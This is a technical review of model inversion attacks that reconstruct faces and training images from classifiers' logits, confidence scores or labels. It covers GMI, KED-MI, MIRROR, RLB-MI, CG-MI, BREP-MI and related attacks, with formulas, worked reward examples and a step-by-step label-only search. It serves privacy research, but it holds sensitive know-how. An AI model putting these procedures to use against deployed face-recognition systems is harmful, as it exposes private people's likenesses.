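Even a complete logit vector does not determine an image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows this with a network that can run in both directions without losing information. The network turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and uses the first few as logits, one per class. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the same logits as the first image but takes everything else from the second.

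For a 64-by-64 greyscale image and 530 classes, such a network would use 530 numbers as logits and leave 3,566 free. An inversion model has to fill in whatever the free numbers describe based on what images usually look like. Better auxiliary data makes the result more convincing, whether or not it matches the hidden photograph.

### Small classifiers and memorised images

Later studies have tried inversion models under conditions less favourable to the attacker. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues considered an attacker with no auxiliary photographs. The attacker asks an image generator such as Stable Diffusion for pictures of each class, discards those that the target model misclassifies, adds noisy copies of the rest and trains the inversion model on the result. Ye and colleagues compared this model with one trained on the target's own training images and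 one trained on random noise. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Images to reconstruct | Scores per image | Generated pictures | Target's own training images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 1.201 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.283 | 0.572 |
| Skin lesions | 2 | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.220 |

Generated pictures were nearly as useful as the real training images, which removes one obstacle for attackers. The errors aren't comparable with those of Yang and colleagues. A mean squared error can't exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the error of 1.201 implies a wider scale.

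The skin classifier's short output vectors hold little information about the image. The classifier distinguishes only melanoma from other lesions, and its two scores add up to one, so each vector contains a single free number. Any two photographs with the same melanoma score must therefore produce the same reconstruction. The inversion model trained on noise did only slightly worse than the others, which suggests that the errors were low mainly because photographs of skin look alike, and that the scores contributed little.

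Ye and colleagues also report how often the target model assigned a reconstruction to the right class: 91.2% for digits, 78.1% for skin lesions and 60.8% for CIFAR-10. These rates are weak evidence that the attack recovered a particular image, because any convincing picture of the right class would count as a success. When the attacker sees only labels, the attack picks one of the generated pictures of the class at random as a typical example and doesn't try to recover the hidden image.

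*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about training images. Li, Fan and colleagues tested how well a decoder, their term for an inversion model, could recover training images from various numbers that a classifier computes. One test used the 384 features that the classifier's last layer turns into logits by taking weighted sums. The logits therefore can't contain more information than these features do.

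The decoder was trained on labelled images from the same source as the private ones. Li and colleagues compared each reconstruction with 1,000 candidate images, including the original. On average over 11 sets of training labels, the original was the closest candidate in 3.0% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the label alone, the decoder's best answer is the mean image of the class. Because that image is the same for every member of the class, its closest candidate can be the correct original for at most one image per class, or 1% of the images when there are ten classes.

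The 3.0% rate looks poor next to Teterwak and colleagues' pictures partly because it comes from a much harsher test, which compares images pixel by pixel. A reconstruction that showed the right object mirrored or shifted would probably fail. The classifiers also differ. Li and colleagues deliberately trained their classifiers to reproduce 99% to 100% of the wrong labels in the training data, and found that this rewrites the final features. A classifier that has memorised its training images may thus retain less visual detail about them than about photographs it has never seen. Teterwak and colleagues showed only images from outside the training set, so their results may overstate what an attacker could recover of the training data.

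### How vectors for training images could leak

Scores that people post from face-rating apps rarely come from training images. The same is true of the scores in an attack that Yang and colleagues imagine, where the attacker is a developer who trains a classifier and an inversion model together, so that the scores retain as much of the image as possible, and then sells the classifier. On faces, joint training cut the average reconstruction error from 0.1072 to 0.0085 and lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78.3% to 76.8%. Adding CelebA to the inversion model's training data had reduced the error about as much, to 0.0083, with an ordinary classifier.

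Data quality checks are a more direct route to training images. Confident learning, a common method for finding wrong labels in large datasets, uses predicted probabilities for every training example. A dataset owner who hires an outside firm to do this could give it a full score vector for each private image. Each image's scores come from models that weren't trained on that image, so they may retain more detail than the final classifier's scores.

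Li and colleagues designed their own check to avoid this exposure. For each image, the owner computes a short list of numbers from the classifier's gradients, 24 numbers for ten classes, and sends the auditor only that list. Their decoder's reconstructions from these lists were no closer to the originals than the mean image of the class. For 0.67% of the images, the original was the closest of the 1,000 candidates to the reconstruction.

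An attacker can also learn about training images without having the output vector for any of them. *Updates-Leak* (2019), by Salem and colleagues, deals with classifiers whose operators keep training them on new data. The attacker submits the same set of images before and after an update and records how the scores change. For example, 100 images and ten classes give 1,000 small differences. An encoder network condenses these differences, and a decoder turns the result into information about the images that the operator added.

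If the operator added a single image, the decoder reconstructs it directly. The researchers first train this decoder as part of an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, so it can generate images of the right kind before it receives any score differences. If the operator added several images, a second attack estimates how many belong to each class, and a third reconstructs them with a modified GAN. An ordinary GAN could pass its discriminator by producing variations on one typical image, so the modified version adds a loss term that pushes the generator to produce a match for every image in the update.

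This attack targets specific training images and needs only ordinary queries, so it fits the threat more closely than leaked vectors do. It depends heavily on scores. Adding one image to a large training set shifts many scores slightly but would rarely change the label of any of the attacker's test images, so an attacker who sees only labels would usually see no difference.

Organisations that train models together may share vectors on purpose. In one such scheme, FedMD, each participant keeps its data and model private. They all run their models on a common set of public images and send the logits to a server, which combines them and returns the result for everyone to learn from. Logits look safer to share than model parameters or gradients, and Takahashi and colleagues agree in *Breaching FedMD* (2023) that they contain less information about the private data.

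The paper nevertheless describes an attack by the server. For each public image, the server has logits from a participant's model and from its own model, which hasn't seen the participant's data. The differences reflect what the participant's model learned from the participant's private images. The server trains an inversion model to reconstruct public images from these pairs of logit vectors. It then constructs a pair representing a strong response to one of the participant's private classes and feeds that pair to the inversion model.

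The participant never sends logits for private images, so the server has no output vector for any one of them. The server uses the same method as image reconstruction but recovers a likeness of the class.

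## Finding a person's face by following confidence scores

Fredrikson and colleagues' MI-Face searched raw pixels for an image that the classifier scored highly as a particular person, but it failed on deep networks. Later attacks search a generator's latent vectors instead, and many need only the classifier's scores to guide the search.

### Searching latent vectors instead of pixels

Zhang and colleagues call their attack GMI, short for generative model inversion. With white-box access and a generator $G$, the attacker looks for the latent vector $z$ whose face gets the highest score for the chosen person $y$:

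$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; \log P(y \mid G(z))$$

Here $P(y \mid G(z))$ is the target model's confidence score for $y$. A generator for 64-by-64 faces may take only 100 numbers as input, so the search has 100 unknowns instead of 12,288. The logarithm makes raising a score from 0.001 to 0.002 count as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, which helps when the first faces look nothing like the person.

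GMI follows the gradient of this objective. By the chain rule, with $x = G(z)$,

$$\nabla_z \log P(y \mid G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top} \, \nabla_x \log P(y \mid x)$$

The matrix $J_G(z)$ gives how much each pixel changes when each latent number changes. Multiplying the pixel gradient by this matrix removes the parts that the generator cannot reproduce, including much of what would make the image less realistic.

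GMI takes 1,500 steps from each of five random starting vectors and keeps the face with the best score. Its objective also includes the discriminator's rating of how real the face looks, with a hundredth of the weight of the first term. An, Tao and colleagues (2022) found in *MIRROR* that removing this rating made little difference. In their test, a discriminator gave blurry reconstructions higher ratings than photographs from its own training data. They suspect that a fully trained discriminator's rating depends only on fine details. The faces therefore look realistic mainly because a generator produces them.

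Zhang and colleagues also tried GMI on private photographs with the middle of the face blocked out. The evaluation classifier recognised 78% to 82% of the completed faces, compared with 34% when a network filled the gap without using the target model. The attacker starts with part of one specific photograph but doesn't have the output vector for the complete one, so the score can only push the missing part towards the person's general appearance.

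Chen and colleagues changed both stages in their own white-box attack, KED-MI. Before training the generator, the attacker submits the public photographs to the target model and records all the scores. The discriminator has one output for each of the $K$ private people and one for generated images. For each public photograph $x$, it learns to reproduce the target model's scores $T_k(x)$ by minimising

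$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x) \log p_{\text{disc}}(k \mid x)$$

The generator learns to match the features that this discriminator extracts from real photographs, so it keeps details that help distinguish the people in the private training set. Another term in its loss favours images that the target model classifies confidently, as it would its training images.

In the second stage, KED-MI searches for a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ instead of a single latent vector. It then draws latent vectors $z = \sigma\epsilon + \mu$ with random $\epsilon$, and each draw gives another picture of the person. When Han and colleagues ran GMI and KED-MI on three CelebA classifiers, GMI's accuracy ranged from 18.5% to 30.0% and KED-MI's from 70.3% to 76.5%.

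### Comparing scores when there are no gradients

An attacker who sees only the scores can't compute the gradient, but can submit two faces and see which gets the higher score for A. *Robust Privacy* (2026) says that such attacks exploit the way a small change to the input changes the output, which gives the attacker a signal to follow from one query to the next.

MIRROR, an attack by An and colleagues, has a version for this setting that uses a genetic algorithm. The attacker generates a large pool of random faces and keeps the latent vectors of those that score highest for A. The algorithm combines parts of these vectors, adds small random changes and tests the resulting faces in the same way. Over many rounds, the pool moves towards faces that the classifier classifies as A.

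MIRROR uses StyleGAN, a generator that can produce faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. StyleGAN's mapping network turns the random input $z$ into a style vector $w$, and its synthesis network turns $w$ into a picture. An and colleagues found $z$ hard to search because similar faces have widely scattered values of $z$. Style vectors are better organised, but searching them can easily lead to values that the mapping network would never produce, which distorts the faces.

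To prevent this, MIRROR undoes the last operation of the mapping network, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.2 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Before that operation, each number follows a bell curve. MIRROR clips it to within one standard deviation of the mean and then reapplies the operation. For example, a style value of −0.3 was −1.5 before the operation. If the bell curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, MIRROR clips −1.5 to −1, which gives a new style value of −0.2.

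An and colleagues tested the score-based version on two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure face recognition and Clarifai. The services assigned every reconstruction to the intended person, but a second model did so for only a little over half of them. Many of the faces may therefore have matched peculiarities of the attacked service more than the person's appearance.

### Training an agent to find the face

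Han and colleagues' attack, RLB-MI, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn a high reward. The attacker trains a new agent for each person. Its task has four parts:

- The state $s_t$ is a latent vector. The first one is random.
- The action $a_t$ is another latent vector, which the agent chooses after seeing the state.
- The update moves the state towards the action: $s_{t+1} = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)a_t$.
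- The reward depends on the scores of the faces that the generator makes from $s_{t+1}$ and $a_t$.

Han and colleagues decided against making each action a small step from the current state, as in ordinary path-finding. The latent space is so large that they expected the agent to explore too little of it and get stuck.

For the face from the new state, let $p_y$ be the score of the intended person and $p_{\text{rival}}$ the highest score of anyone else. For the face from the action, let $q_y$ be the score of the intended person. The three parts of the reward are

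$$r_1 = \log p_y, \qquad r_2 = \log q_y, \qquad r_3 = \log \max(\varepsilon,\; p_y - p_{\text{rival}})$$

The third part, $r_3$, is the logarithm of the difference between the person's confidence score and the highest score for anyone else. If that difference is zero or negative, the reward uses $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$ instead, because only positive numbers have a real logarithm. The total reward is $2r_1 + 2r_2 + 8r_3$.

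Suppose the attacker wants A's face. The face from the new state scores 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, the highest-scoring other person, and the face from the action scores 0.60 for A. Then $r_1 = \log 0.50 = -0.69$, $r_2 = \log 0.60 = -0.51$ and $r_3 = \log 0.20 = -1.61$. The reward is $2(-0.69) + 2(-0.51) + 8(-1.61) = -15.28$. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| A's score (new state) | Best rival's score (new state) | A's score (action) | Reward |
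|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −15.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −9.74 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −132.37 |

In the second case, A's scores are the same but the rival's score is lower, so the reward improves. In the third, B scores higher than A and $r_3$ drops to its minimum of −16.12. Multiplying by the weight of 8 makes this a large penalty.

In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 and limited each episode, or attempt, to a single step. The new state is then identical to the action, $r_1$ equals $r_2$, and the reward reduces to $4\log p_y + 8r_3$. The agent learns to map any random vector directly to a latent vector for A's face instead of moving through the latent space.

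The reward is informative even when A's score is far below the top label's. Suppose one face scores 0.0001 for A, another scores 0.001, and the classifier labels both as B. With $\alpha$ at 0, the second face earns about 9.2 more reward, so the agent can improve long before it produces a face that the classifier labels as A. An attacker who sees only labels would learn nothing from comparing the two faces.

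RLB-MI correctly reconstructed 65.9%, 80.4% and 79.3% of people from the three CelebA classifiers, beating KED-MI on two of them without access to gradients. A later white-box attack, PLG-MI, outperforms KED-MI. *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists PLG-MI at 97% to 100% on the same three designs. RLB-MI depends on well-matched auxiliary data. With a generator trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA, its accuracy on one classifier fell from 79.3% to 43.3%.

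### What changes RLB-MI's accuracy

Han and colleagues tried three learning algorithms on the same classifier:

| Learning algorithm | Attack accuracy | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.380 | 1,532 |
| TD3 | 0.677 | 1,326 |
| SAC | 0.793 | 1,226 |

TD3 refines DDPG by correcting its tendency to overestimate future rewards. SAC also rewards the agent for varying its actions, so it explores more. Han and colleagues attribute SAC's success to its robustness, which matters because the agent gets a new random vector in every episode and A's score can change sharply after small changes. Attack accuracy more than doubled from DDPG to SAC, although the target model returned the same kind of scores. Low accuracy may therefore result from a poor search, so it is weak evidence of how much the scores could reveal.

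The higher the factor $\alpha$, the more of the random starting vector remains in the result. When $\alpha$ is 0, the agent looks only for the single best face it can find. Han and colleagues generated 1,000 images of one person at each setting and found that higher values gave more varied images but lower accuracy.

Training for too long also reduces accuracy. Accuracy peaked after 25,000 episodes on PubFig83 and after 36,000 on FaceScrub, which has more people. Han and colleagues attribute the later decline to overfitting, where the agent keeps adapting to the target model in ways that don't carry over to the evaluation classifier. A real attacker has no evaluation classifier trained on the people in the private data, so they can't easily tell when to stop.

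Sometimes the attack fools the evaluation classifier too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, ran RLB-MI on high-resolution classifiers and found badly distorted faces that the evaluation classifier still confidently assigned to the intended person. They argue that the long search turns some images into adversarial examples, which exploit weaknesses that several classifiers share. Their measurements fit this explanation. On one ResNet-50 classifier, RLB-MI had an attack accuracy of 63.3% against MIRROR's 44.9%, but its images were further from the private photographs, with a KNN distance of 323 against 289. In Han and colleagues' tests on small CelebA images, RLB-MI did better than MIRROR on both measures.

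### Score-based searches since 2024

Liu, Jiang and Lin (2024) returned to evolutionary search in *Breaking the Black-Box*. Their attack, CG-MI, uses an algorithm called CMA-ES, which draws a batch of latent vectors from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by how well the faces generated from them score. Before drawing the next batch, it shifts the distribution towards the best vectors and stretches it in the directions that improved the scores.

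When they searched StyleGAN2's style vectors directly, the target model gave the resulting faces high scores but the evaluation model didn't. MIRROR's clipping addresses the same problem. CG-MI instead searches the 512 numbers of the random input $z$ and uses the mapping network to compute the style vector, which has 7,168 numbers in their setup. An and colleagues had advised against searching $z$, but their detailed example followed gradients in small steps. CMA-ES compares faces from a wider region, so it may be less affected by similar faces being scattered.

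CG-MI then randomly resizes, stretches and flips its best images and keeps the one with the highest average score for the target. This favours faces whose scores don't depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Liu, Jiang and Lin report that CG-MI, using generators trained on other datasets, improves on the best earlier score-based attack by more than 49% on CelebA and 58% on FaceScrub. Some of this gain may come from StyleGAN2, since RLB-MI used an older and weaker generator. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an attack with a similar final selection. The attack uses scores to choose which latent vectors to start from and which images to keep, and uses gradients computed from normalised logits to guide the search in between.

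*Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies KED-MI's idea of searching for a distribution to the case where the attacker sees only confidence scores. Its attack, DBB-MI, trains one agent to choose the distribution's mean and another to choose its spread. The agents share most of their reward, but each also has a term that measures the effect of its own choice. Bao and colleagues add a penalty meant to discourage resemblance to other people, though its formula contains only the target person's score.

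DBB-MI had success rates of 85.8% to 91.6% on three CelebA classifiers, compared with 64.2% to 81.2% for RLB-MI. Bao and colleagues counted a face as a success only if the target model also recognised it. On FaceScrub, DBB-MI did slightly worse than RLB-MI, with 37.5% against 42.0%. The choice of algorithm again mattered a great deal. Two other ways of training the pair of agents reached only 34.1% and 46.2%, compared with 85.8% for the chosen one. For about a third of 200 people, at most half of the faces drawn from the finished distribution matched the intended person.

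*PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) keeps RLB-MI's update rule and its weights of 2, 2 and 8 but changes the learning algorithm and the reward. The attacker can see the confidence scores, but the reward as printed in the paper uses only labels. The agent receives a fixed amount if the state's face has the right label, the same amount if the action's face does, and a bonus if the two labels differ. With 1,000 people, a random face would rarely have the right label, and the agent could receive the bonus even when both labels are wrong, as long as they differ.

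Shou nevertheless reports an accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 76.3% for RLB-MI. The paper's text gives 79.7% as the result for VGG16, but a table lists 72.6% for VGG16 and 79.7% for another classifier. The paper also describes 79.7% as an improvement on KED-MI's 82.4%. These contradictions make the result weak evidence that an agent can do as well from labels as from scores.

### Using the whole vector

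*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* gives a general formula for score-based attacks that includes the complete score vector for every query. The search methods above use much less of that vector. RLB-MI's reward depends on two of the 1,000 scores, the target person's and the highest score among the other people. DBB-MI's reward depends only on the target's score, and An and colleagues assume that the attacker sees no other score.

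The other scores have an indirect effect, because all the scores add up to one, but it makes no difference whom they belong to. If C and D swapped theirs, $\log P(y \mid G(z))$ and RLB-MI's reward would stay the same. So would the loss that CG-MI minimises, which depends on the other outputs only through their overall size. The searches therefore don't use information about which other people a face resembles.

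One score per query can be enough to find a person's face. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) discusses attacks on systems that compare a submitted face with an enrolled person and return only a similarity score. The attacker adjusts the face to raise that score, much as MIRROR does with a confidence score.

Some attacks use the complete vector of scores to train a network rather than to choose the next face. KED-MI uses it to train its discriminator. P2I, the attack by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, uses it to train an encoder, extending the inversion models that Yang and colleagues used for image reconstruction. The encoder converts the logarithms of the scores into a StyleGAN style vector, which StyleGAN turns into a face. The attacker trains the encoder on the public photographs that score highest for each private person.

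To reconstruct A, the attacker takes the score vectors of the public photographs that most resemble A and raises A's score slightly in each. The encoder converts each vector into a style vector, and P2I averages the results. The idea is that each lookalike shares some of A's features. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler inputs, using FFHQ as auxiliary data:

| Input to the encoder | PubFig83 | FaceScrub | CelebA |
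|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A and 0 for everyone else | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Average of the lookalikes' score vectors | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Each lookalike's vector, averaging the style vectors | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The first row doesn't prove that the losing scores contain this much information about A. The encoder had trained on real score vectors, and a vector of zeros with a single 1 is unlike any of them. Yang and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave shortened vectors to an inversion model trained on full ones. A fairer test would train a separate encoder on vectors without the losing scores.

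P2I also relies on an outside face-recognition network, which checks during training that each reconstruction shows the same person as the original photograph. Without that check, accuracy on CelebA fell from 0.49 to 0.03. RLB-MI, whose reward includes no such check, reached 0.33 in the same setting, so we can't credit the difference between the two attacks to the full vector alone.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use the full vector to find a good starting point for the search. Their attack, SMILE, submits 2,500 generated faces to the target model and trains a surrogate model to reproduce the complete outputs. The attacker has the surrogate's parameters, so a white-box attack on it can produce a first version of A's face. A gradient-free search then improves that face using the target model's score for A.

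In an experiment with 20,000 generated faces, the target model covered 8,631 people, but 65.9% of them were never the label for any face. An attacker with only the labels would have had no example of these people, whereas the full confidence vectors give a score for every person on every face. SMILE uses these scores to count how often each person appears among a face's ten highest, and in training it gives more weight to faces whose top match rarely appears.

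This weighting and two other changes to the training raised one surrogate's accuracy on the private photographs from 5.0% to 21.8%, using 2,500 generated faces each time. The surrogate was still a poor copy, but a useful starting point. In one set of tests on a classifier for the CASIA face collection, SMILE's success rate was 38% to 48%, depending on the surrogate's design, compared with 29% for MIRROR and 16% for RLB-MI. On a VGG16 classifier, SMILE did no better than RLB-MI (70% to 72%, compared with 71%), although Li, Zhang and colleagues found distorted faces among RLB-MI's successes on that classifier.

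## Finding a person's face from labels alone

A score-based search such as RLB-MI builds on the faces that score higher for A. An attacker who sees only labels can't rank faces this way or estimate a gradient from tiny changes.

BREP-MI (boundary-repelling model inversion) uses larger changes to guide its search. Like RLB-MI, it searches the latent vectors of a generator trained on public faces. The attacker alters a face in many random directions and checks which alterations lose the label A. These show where the model stops assigning that label, so the attacker moves in the opposite direction. The result is a class reconstruction, which *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, lists as a prototype of a class or identity.

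### Why the attack moves away from the boundary

The latent vectors whose faces get the label A form a region. The label changes to someone else's name at the region's edge, called the decision boundary. Kahla and colleagues assume that faces far from this boundary are typical of A, while faces close to it could almost pass for another person.

They express this as a difference between two outputs. If $f_j$ is the classifier's logit or confidence score for person $j$, and $G(z)$ is the face that the generator makes from the latent vector $z$, then

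$$M_A(z) = f_A(G(z)) - \max_{j \neq A} f_j(G(z))$$

This difference is positive inside A's region and zero on the boundary, and the attacker wants to make it as large as possible. RLB-MI's reward includes the logarithm of the same difference, which an attacker who can see the scores can calculate. A label shows only whether the difference is positive, so BREP-MI uses distance from the boundary as a substitute for its size.

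A face far from the decision boundary is plausibly, but not necessarily, typical of person A. The boundary depends on which other people the classifier can identify, so the farthest face may exaggerate the features that distinguish A from them. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes BREP-MI as steering towards dense regions of the class, but the attack never measures how common a face is and relies on the generator to keep the faces ordinary.

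### The search step by step

With Kahla and colleagues' settings, the attack on person A works as follows:

1. Generate random faces until the classifier labels one of them A. Start from its latent vector $z$, with a radius $R$ of 2.
2. Choose 32 random points on a sphere of radius $R$ around $z$, generate a face from each and submit the faces to the classifier.
3. If all 32 get the label A, save $z$, multiply the radius by 1.3 and return to step 2.
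4. Otherwise, average the directions of the points that lost the label and take a step in the opposite direction.
5. Submit the face at the new position. If its label is still A, continue from there. If not, go back to the previous position. Either way, return to step 2 and draw new random points.
6. Stop after 1,000 iterations at the same radius without success, and output the last saved $z$.

The average in step 4 is the attack's substitute for a gradient:

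$$\widehat{M}_A(z, R) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi_A(z + R u_n)\, u_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of points, and each $u_n$ is a random vector of length 1. The factor $\Phi_A$ is 0 if the point gets the label A and −1 otherwise. Points inside the region therefore contribute nothing, and each point outside moves the search away from it. The new position is $z + \alpha \widehat{M}_A(z,R)$, where $\alpha$ is a third of the radius, capped at 3.

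In a small example with invented numbers, each latent vector has two numbers and the search uses six points instead of 32. The classifier returns B whenever the first number is negative, C when only the second is negative, and A otherwise. The search is at (0.5, 1) with a radius of 2.

| Direction | Point queried | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.5, 1) | A | (0, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 2.73) | A | (0, 0) |
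| (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, 2.73) | B | (0.5, −0.87) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1.5, 1) | B | (1, 0) |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.5, −0.73) | B | (0.5, 0.87) |
| (0.5, −0.87) | (1.5, −0.73) | C | (−0.5, 0.87) |

The contributions add up to (1.5, 0.87), and dividing by six gives (0.25, 0.14). Multiplying by $\alpha$, which is 2/3 here, gives a step of (0.17, 0.10), so the search moves to (0.67, 1.10). It has moved away from both boundaries, but it moved away from B's more, which was closer. The radius stays at 2 until all six points fall inside A's region.

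BREP-MI uses only whether the model labels a point as the target person, so each query supplies at most one bit. When the model returns someone else's label, the attack does not use that person's identity, even though it gives a little information about whom the face resembles.

### How closely the estimate follows the gradient

Kahla and colleagues prove that for a linear model the estimate, averaged over many random points, approaches the direction of the true gradient $\nabla M_A(z)$ as the radius grows. They measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way:

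$$\cos\angle \;\geq\; 1 - \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{M_A(z)^2\,(d-1)^2}{\delta^2 R^2\, \lVert \nabla M_A(z) \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. In a linear model, $M_A(z)$ divided by the length of its gradient is the distance from $z$ to the boundary. The possible error therefore depends on the ratio of that distance to the radius $R$, and shrinks to zero as $R$ grows.

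If the boundary is a single flat surface, the part of the sphere beyond it is a cap centred on the direction that leads straight to the boundary. Sideways contributions from the cap cancel on average, so the average direction is exactly right at any radius large enough to cross the boundary. A larger radius still helps because more of the 32 points land outside, which makes the estimate less noisy.

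Each estimate is still noisy. If the latent vector has 100 numbers and half of the 32 points fall outside, its cosine is typically only about 0.3. Most of each step goes sideways, but the search makes progress because the sideways parts tend to cancel over hundreds of steps. Using more points per step would reduce the noise but leave fewer steps for the same number of queries. In tests by Kahla and colleagues, extra steps worked slightly better when few queries were allowed, and extra points worked better when many were.

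BREP-MI adapts its proof from *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019), which uses labels for the opposite purpose, to find the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. HopSkipJumpAttack therefore stays on the boundary, where even a tiny sphere has points on both sides and the estimate becomes exact as the radius shrinks to zero. BREP-MI starts inside the region, where all the points on a tiny sphere would get the same label and the estimate would be zero, so it needs a sphere large enough to reach the boundary.

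The boundaries of deep networks are curved, and a large sphere is then a disadvantage. Let $L$ measure how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. Kahla and colleagues' bound for this case allows an error proportional to

$$\frac{(d-1)^2}{\lVert \nabla M_A(z) \rVert^2}\left(\frac{M_A(z)^2}{\delta^2 R^2} + \delta^2 L^2 R^2 + 4 L\, M_A(z)\right)$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as the radius grows, but the second increases because a distant point may cross a part of the boundary that is only weakly related to the direction of the gradient at $z$. Agreement should therefore improve up to some radius and then get worse. The third term doesn't depend on the radius, so on a curved boundary the bound never guarantees perfect agreement.

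### Progress by radius on CelebA

Kahla and colleagues recorded how the attack progressed for 300 people from CelebA. They counted a person as reaching a radius when all 32 points on a sphere of that radius got the right label. They then tested the face at the sphere's centre with the evaluation classifier. The table shows most of the radii, with the paper's percentages converted to numbers of people.

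| Radius | People who reached it | Average iterations to reach it | Faces recognised | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 300 | 37 | 69 | 23.00% |
| 3.38 | 300 | 103 | 135 | 45.00% |
| 5.71 | 300 | 231 | 191 | 63.67% |
| 7.43 | 300 | 336 | 215 | 71.67% |
| 9.65 | 291 | 503 | 226 | 77.66% |
| 12.55 | 213 | 747 | 171 | 80.28% |
| 16.31 | 61 | 940 | 43 | 70.49% |
| 21.21 | 5 | 1,122 | 3 | 60.00% |
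| 27.57 | 2 | 694 | 1 | 50.00% |
| 35.84 | 1 | 877 | 0 | 0.00% |

Every row up to a radius of 7.43 covers the same 300 people, so the rise from 23% to 71.67% is a real improvement in the faces. At radius 2, the target model already gave all 300 faces the right label, but the evaluation classifier recognised only 23% of them. The rise is the best evidence for the premise, because the attack used no scores and the search didn't use the evaluation classifier.

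The later rows are harder to interpret because they cover fewer people. The peak of 80.28% covers only the 71% of people who reached a radius of 12.55, and they may have been easier to reconstruct from the start. The lower figures after that cover 61 people and then five or fewer.

For each person, the final output is the face at the largest radius reached, and the evaluation classifier recognised 227 of these 300 faces. If the attack had stopped at a radius of 9.65 for everyone, the classifier would have recognised at least 226. Continuing beyond that radius therefore gained at most one face overall, although it took hundreds more iterations per person.

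Kahla and colleagues attribute the decline to less accurate estimates at large radii, which their theory predicts. The generator may also contribute, because it trained on latent vectors much shorter than those the attack reaches at this radius. A latent vector of 100 random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, has a length of about 10, while a point on a sphere of radius 16.31 around it typically has a length of about 19. Faces generated from such points may be distorted, and their labels may reveal little about A.

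The radius can also be much larger than the distance to the boundary. In 100 dimensions, a random point on the sphere typically lies only about a tenth of the radius from the center in any particular direction. With a single flat boundary 2.5 away, all 32 points on a sphere of radius 12.55 would stay inside almost half the time, and the attack can try up to 1,000 times at each radius. A large radius shows that most random changes of that size leave the label intact, but some much smaller changes may still alter it.

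BREP-MI's faces may be good because they keep the person's label when changed at random. Kahla and colleagues suggest that the white-box attack GMI often stops at a narrow peak, where one face scores highly but similar faces don't. BREP-MI and KED-MI both look for a group of similar faces that the classifier assigns to the person. In this test, BREP-MI was more than twice as accurate as GMI, even though it used only labels.

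### When to stop

As with RLB-MI, the attacker can't see the accuracy, and the radius is a poor substitute for it. As the radius grows, accuracy first rises and then falls, and the attacker can't tell from the labels where the change occurs. Kahla and colleagues acknowledge this problem and observed the same pattern with every dataset and classifier they tried.

The rule of giving up after 1,000 iterations at one radius worked well on CelebA mainly because few people reached the radii where accuracy declined. The researchers also tuned the settings by hand in their evaluations. An attacker without private photographs for comparison couldn't tune them the same way and might choose worse ones.

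### How much the starting face matters

The search starts from the first random face that gets the target label, and the choice of starting face has little effect on overall accuracy. Kahla and colleagues ran the CelebA attack with three different random starts and obtained accuracies of 75.67%, 76.33% and 75.67% (227, 229 and 227 recognised faces). The totals don't show whether the attack succeeded on the same people each time, but in the published examples different starting faces led to similar final faces.

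Other researchers' results are close to these. Han and colleagues measured 72.1% on a similar CelebA classifier, and Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, measured 73.9%. On a ResNet-152 classifier, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 71.5% for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels to 50.3% for pictures of 128 by 128.

The attack can also succeed when its starting image doesn't look like the target. In a test with handwritten digits, Kahla and colleagues trained the generator on 5 to 9 and attacked a classifier that covered only 0 to 4. The first image that the classifier labelled 0 looked like a 6, and the final one looked more like a 0. The first images for 2 and 3 were noise, but the attack still reconstructed the 3. It succeeded on four of the five digits overall.

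### When no random face gets the label

BREP-MI can't start until the model labels a random face as the target person, whereas an attacker who sees confidence scores can start from any face. Han and colleagues object that no one can predict how many queries finding such a face will take, and that for some people it may never happen.

Finding the first faces was feasible on the usual CelebA classifiers. *Trap-MID* (2024) reports that 553 rounds of sampling produced a first face for each of the 1,000 people. In a separate test that needed first faces for any 300 people, two rounds were enough, so each round must have included at least 150 faces. If rounds were the same size in both tests, covering all 1,000 people took at least 83,000 faces. About 7,500 would have been enough on average if every name were equally likely to come up, so some names evidently come up far less often than others.

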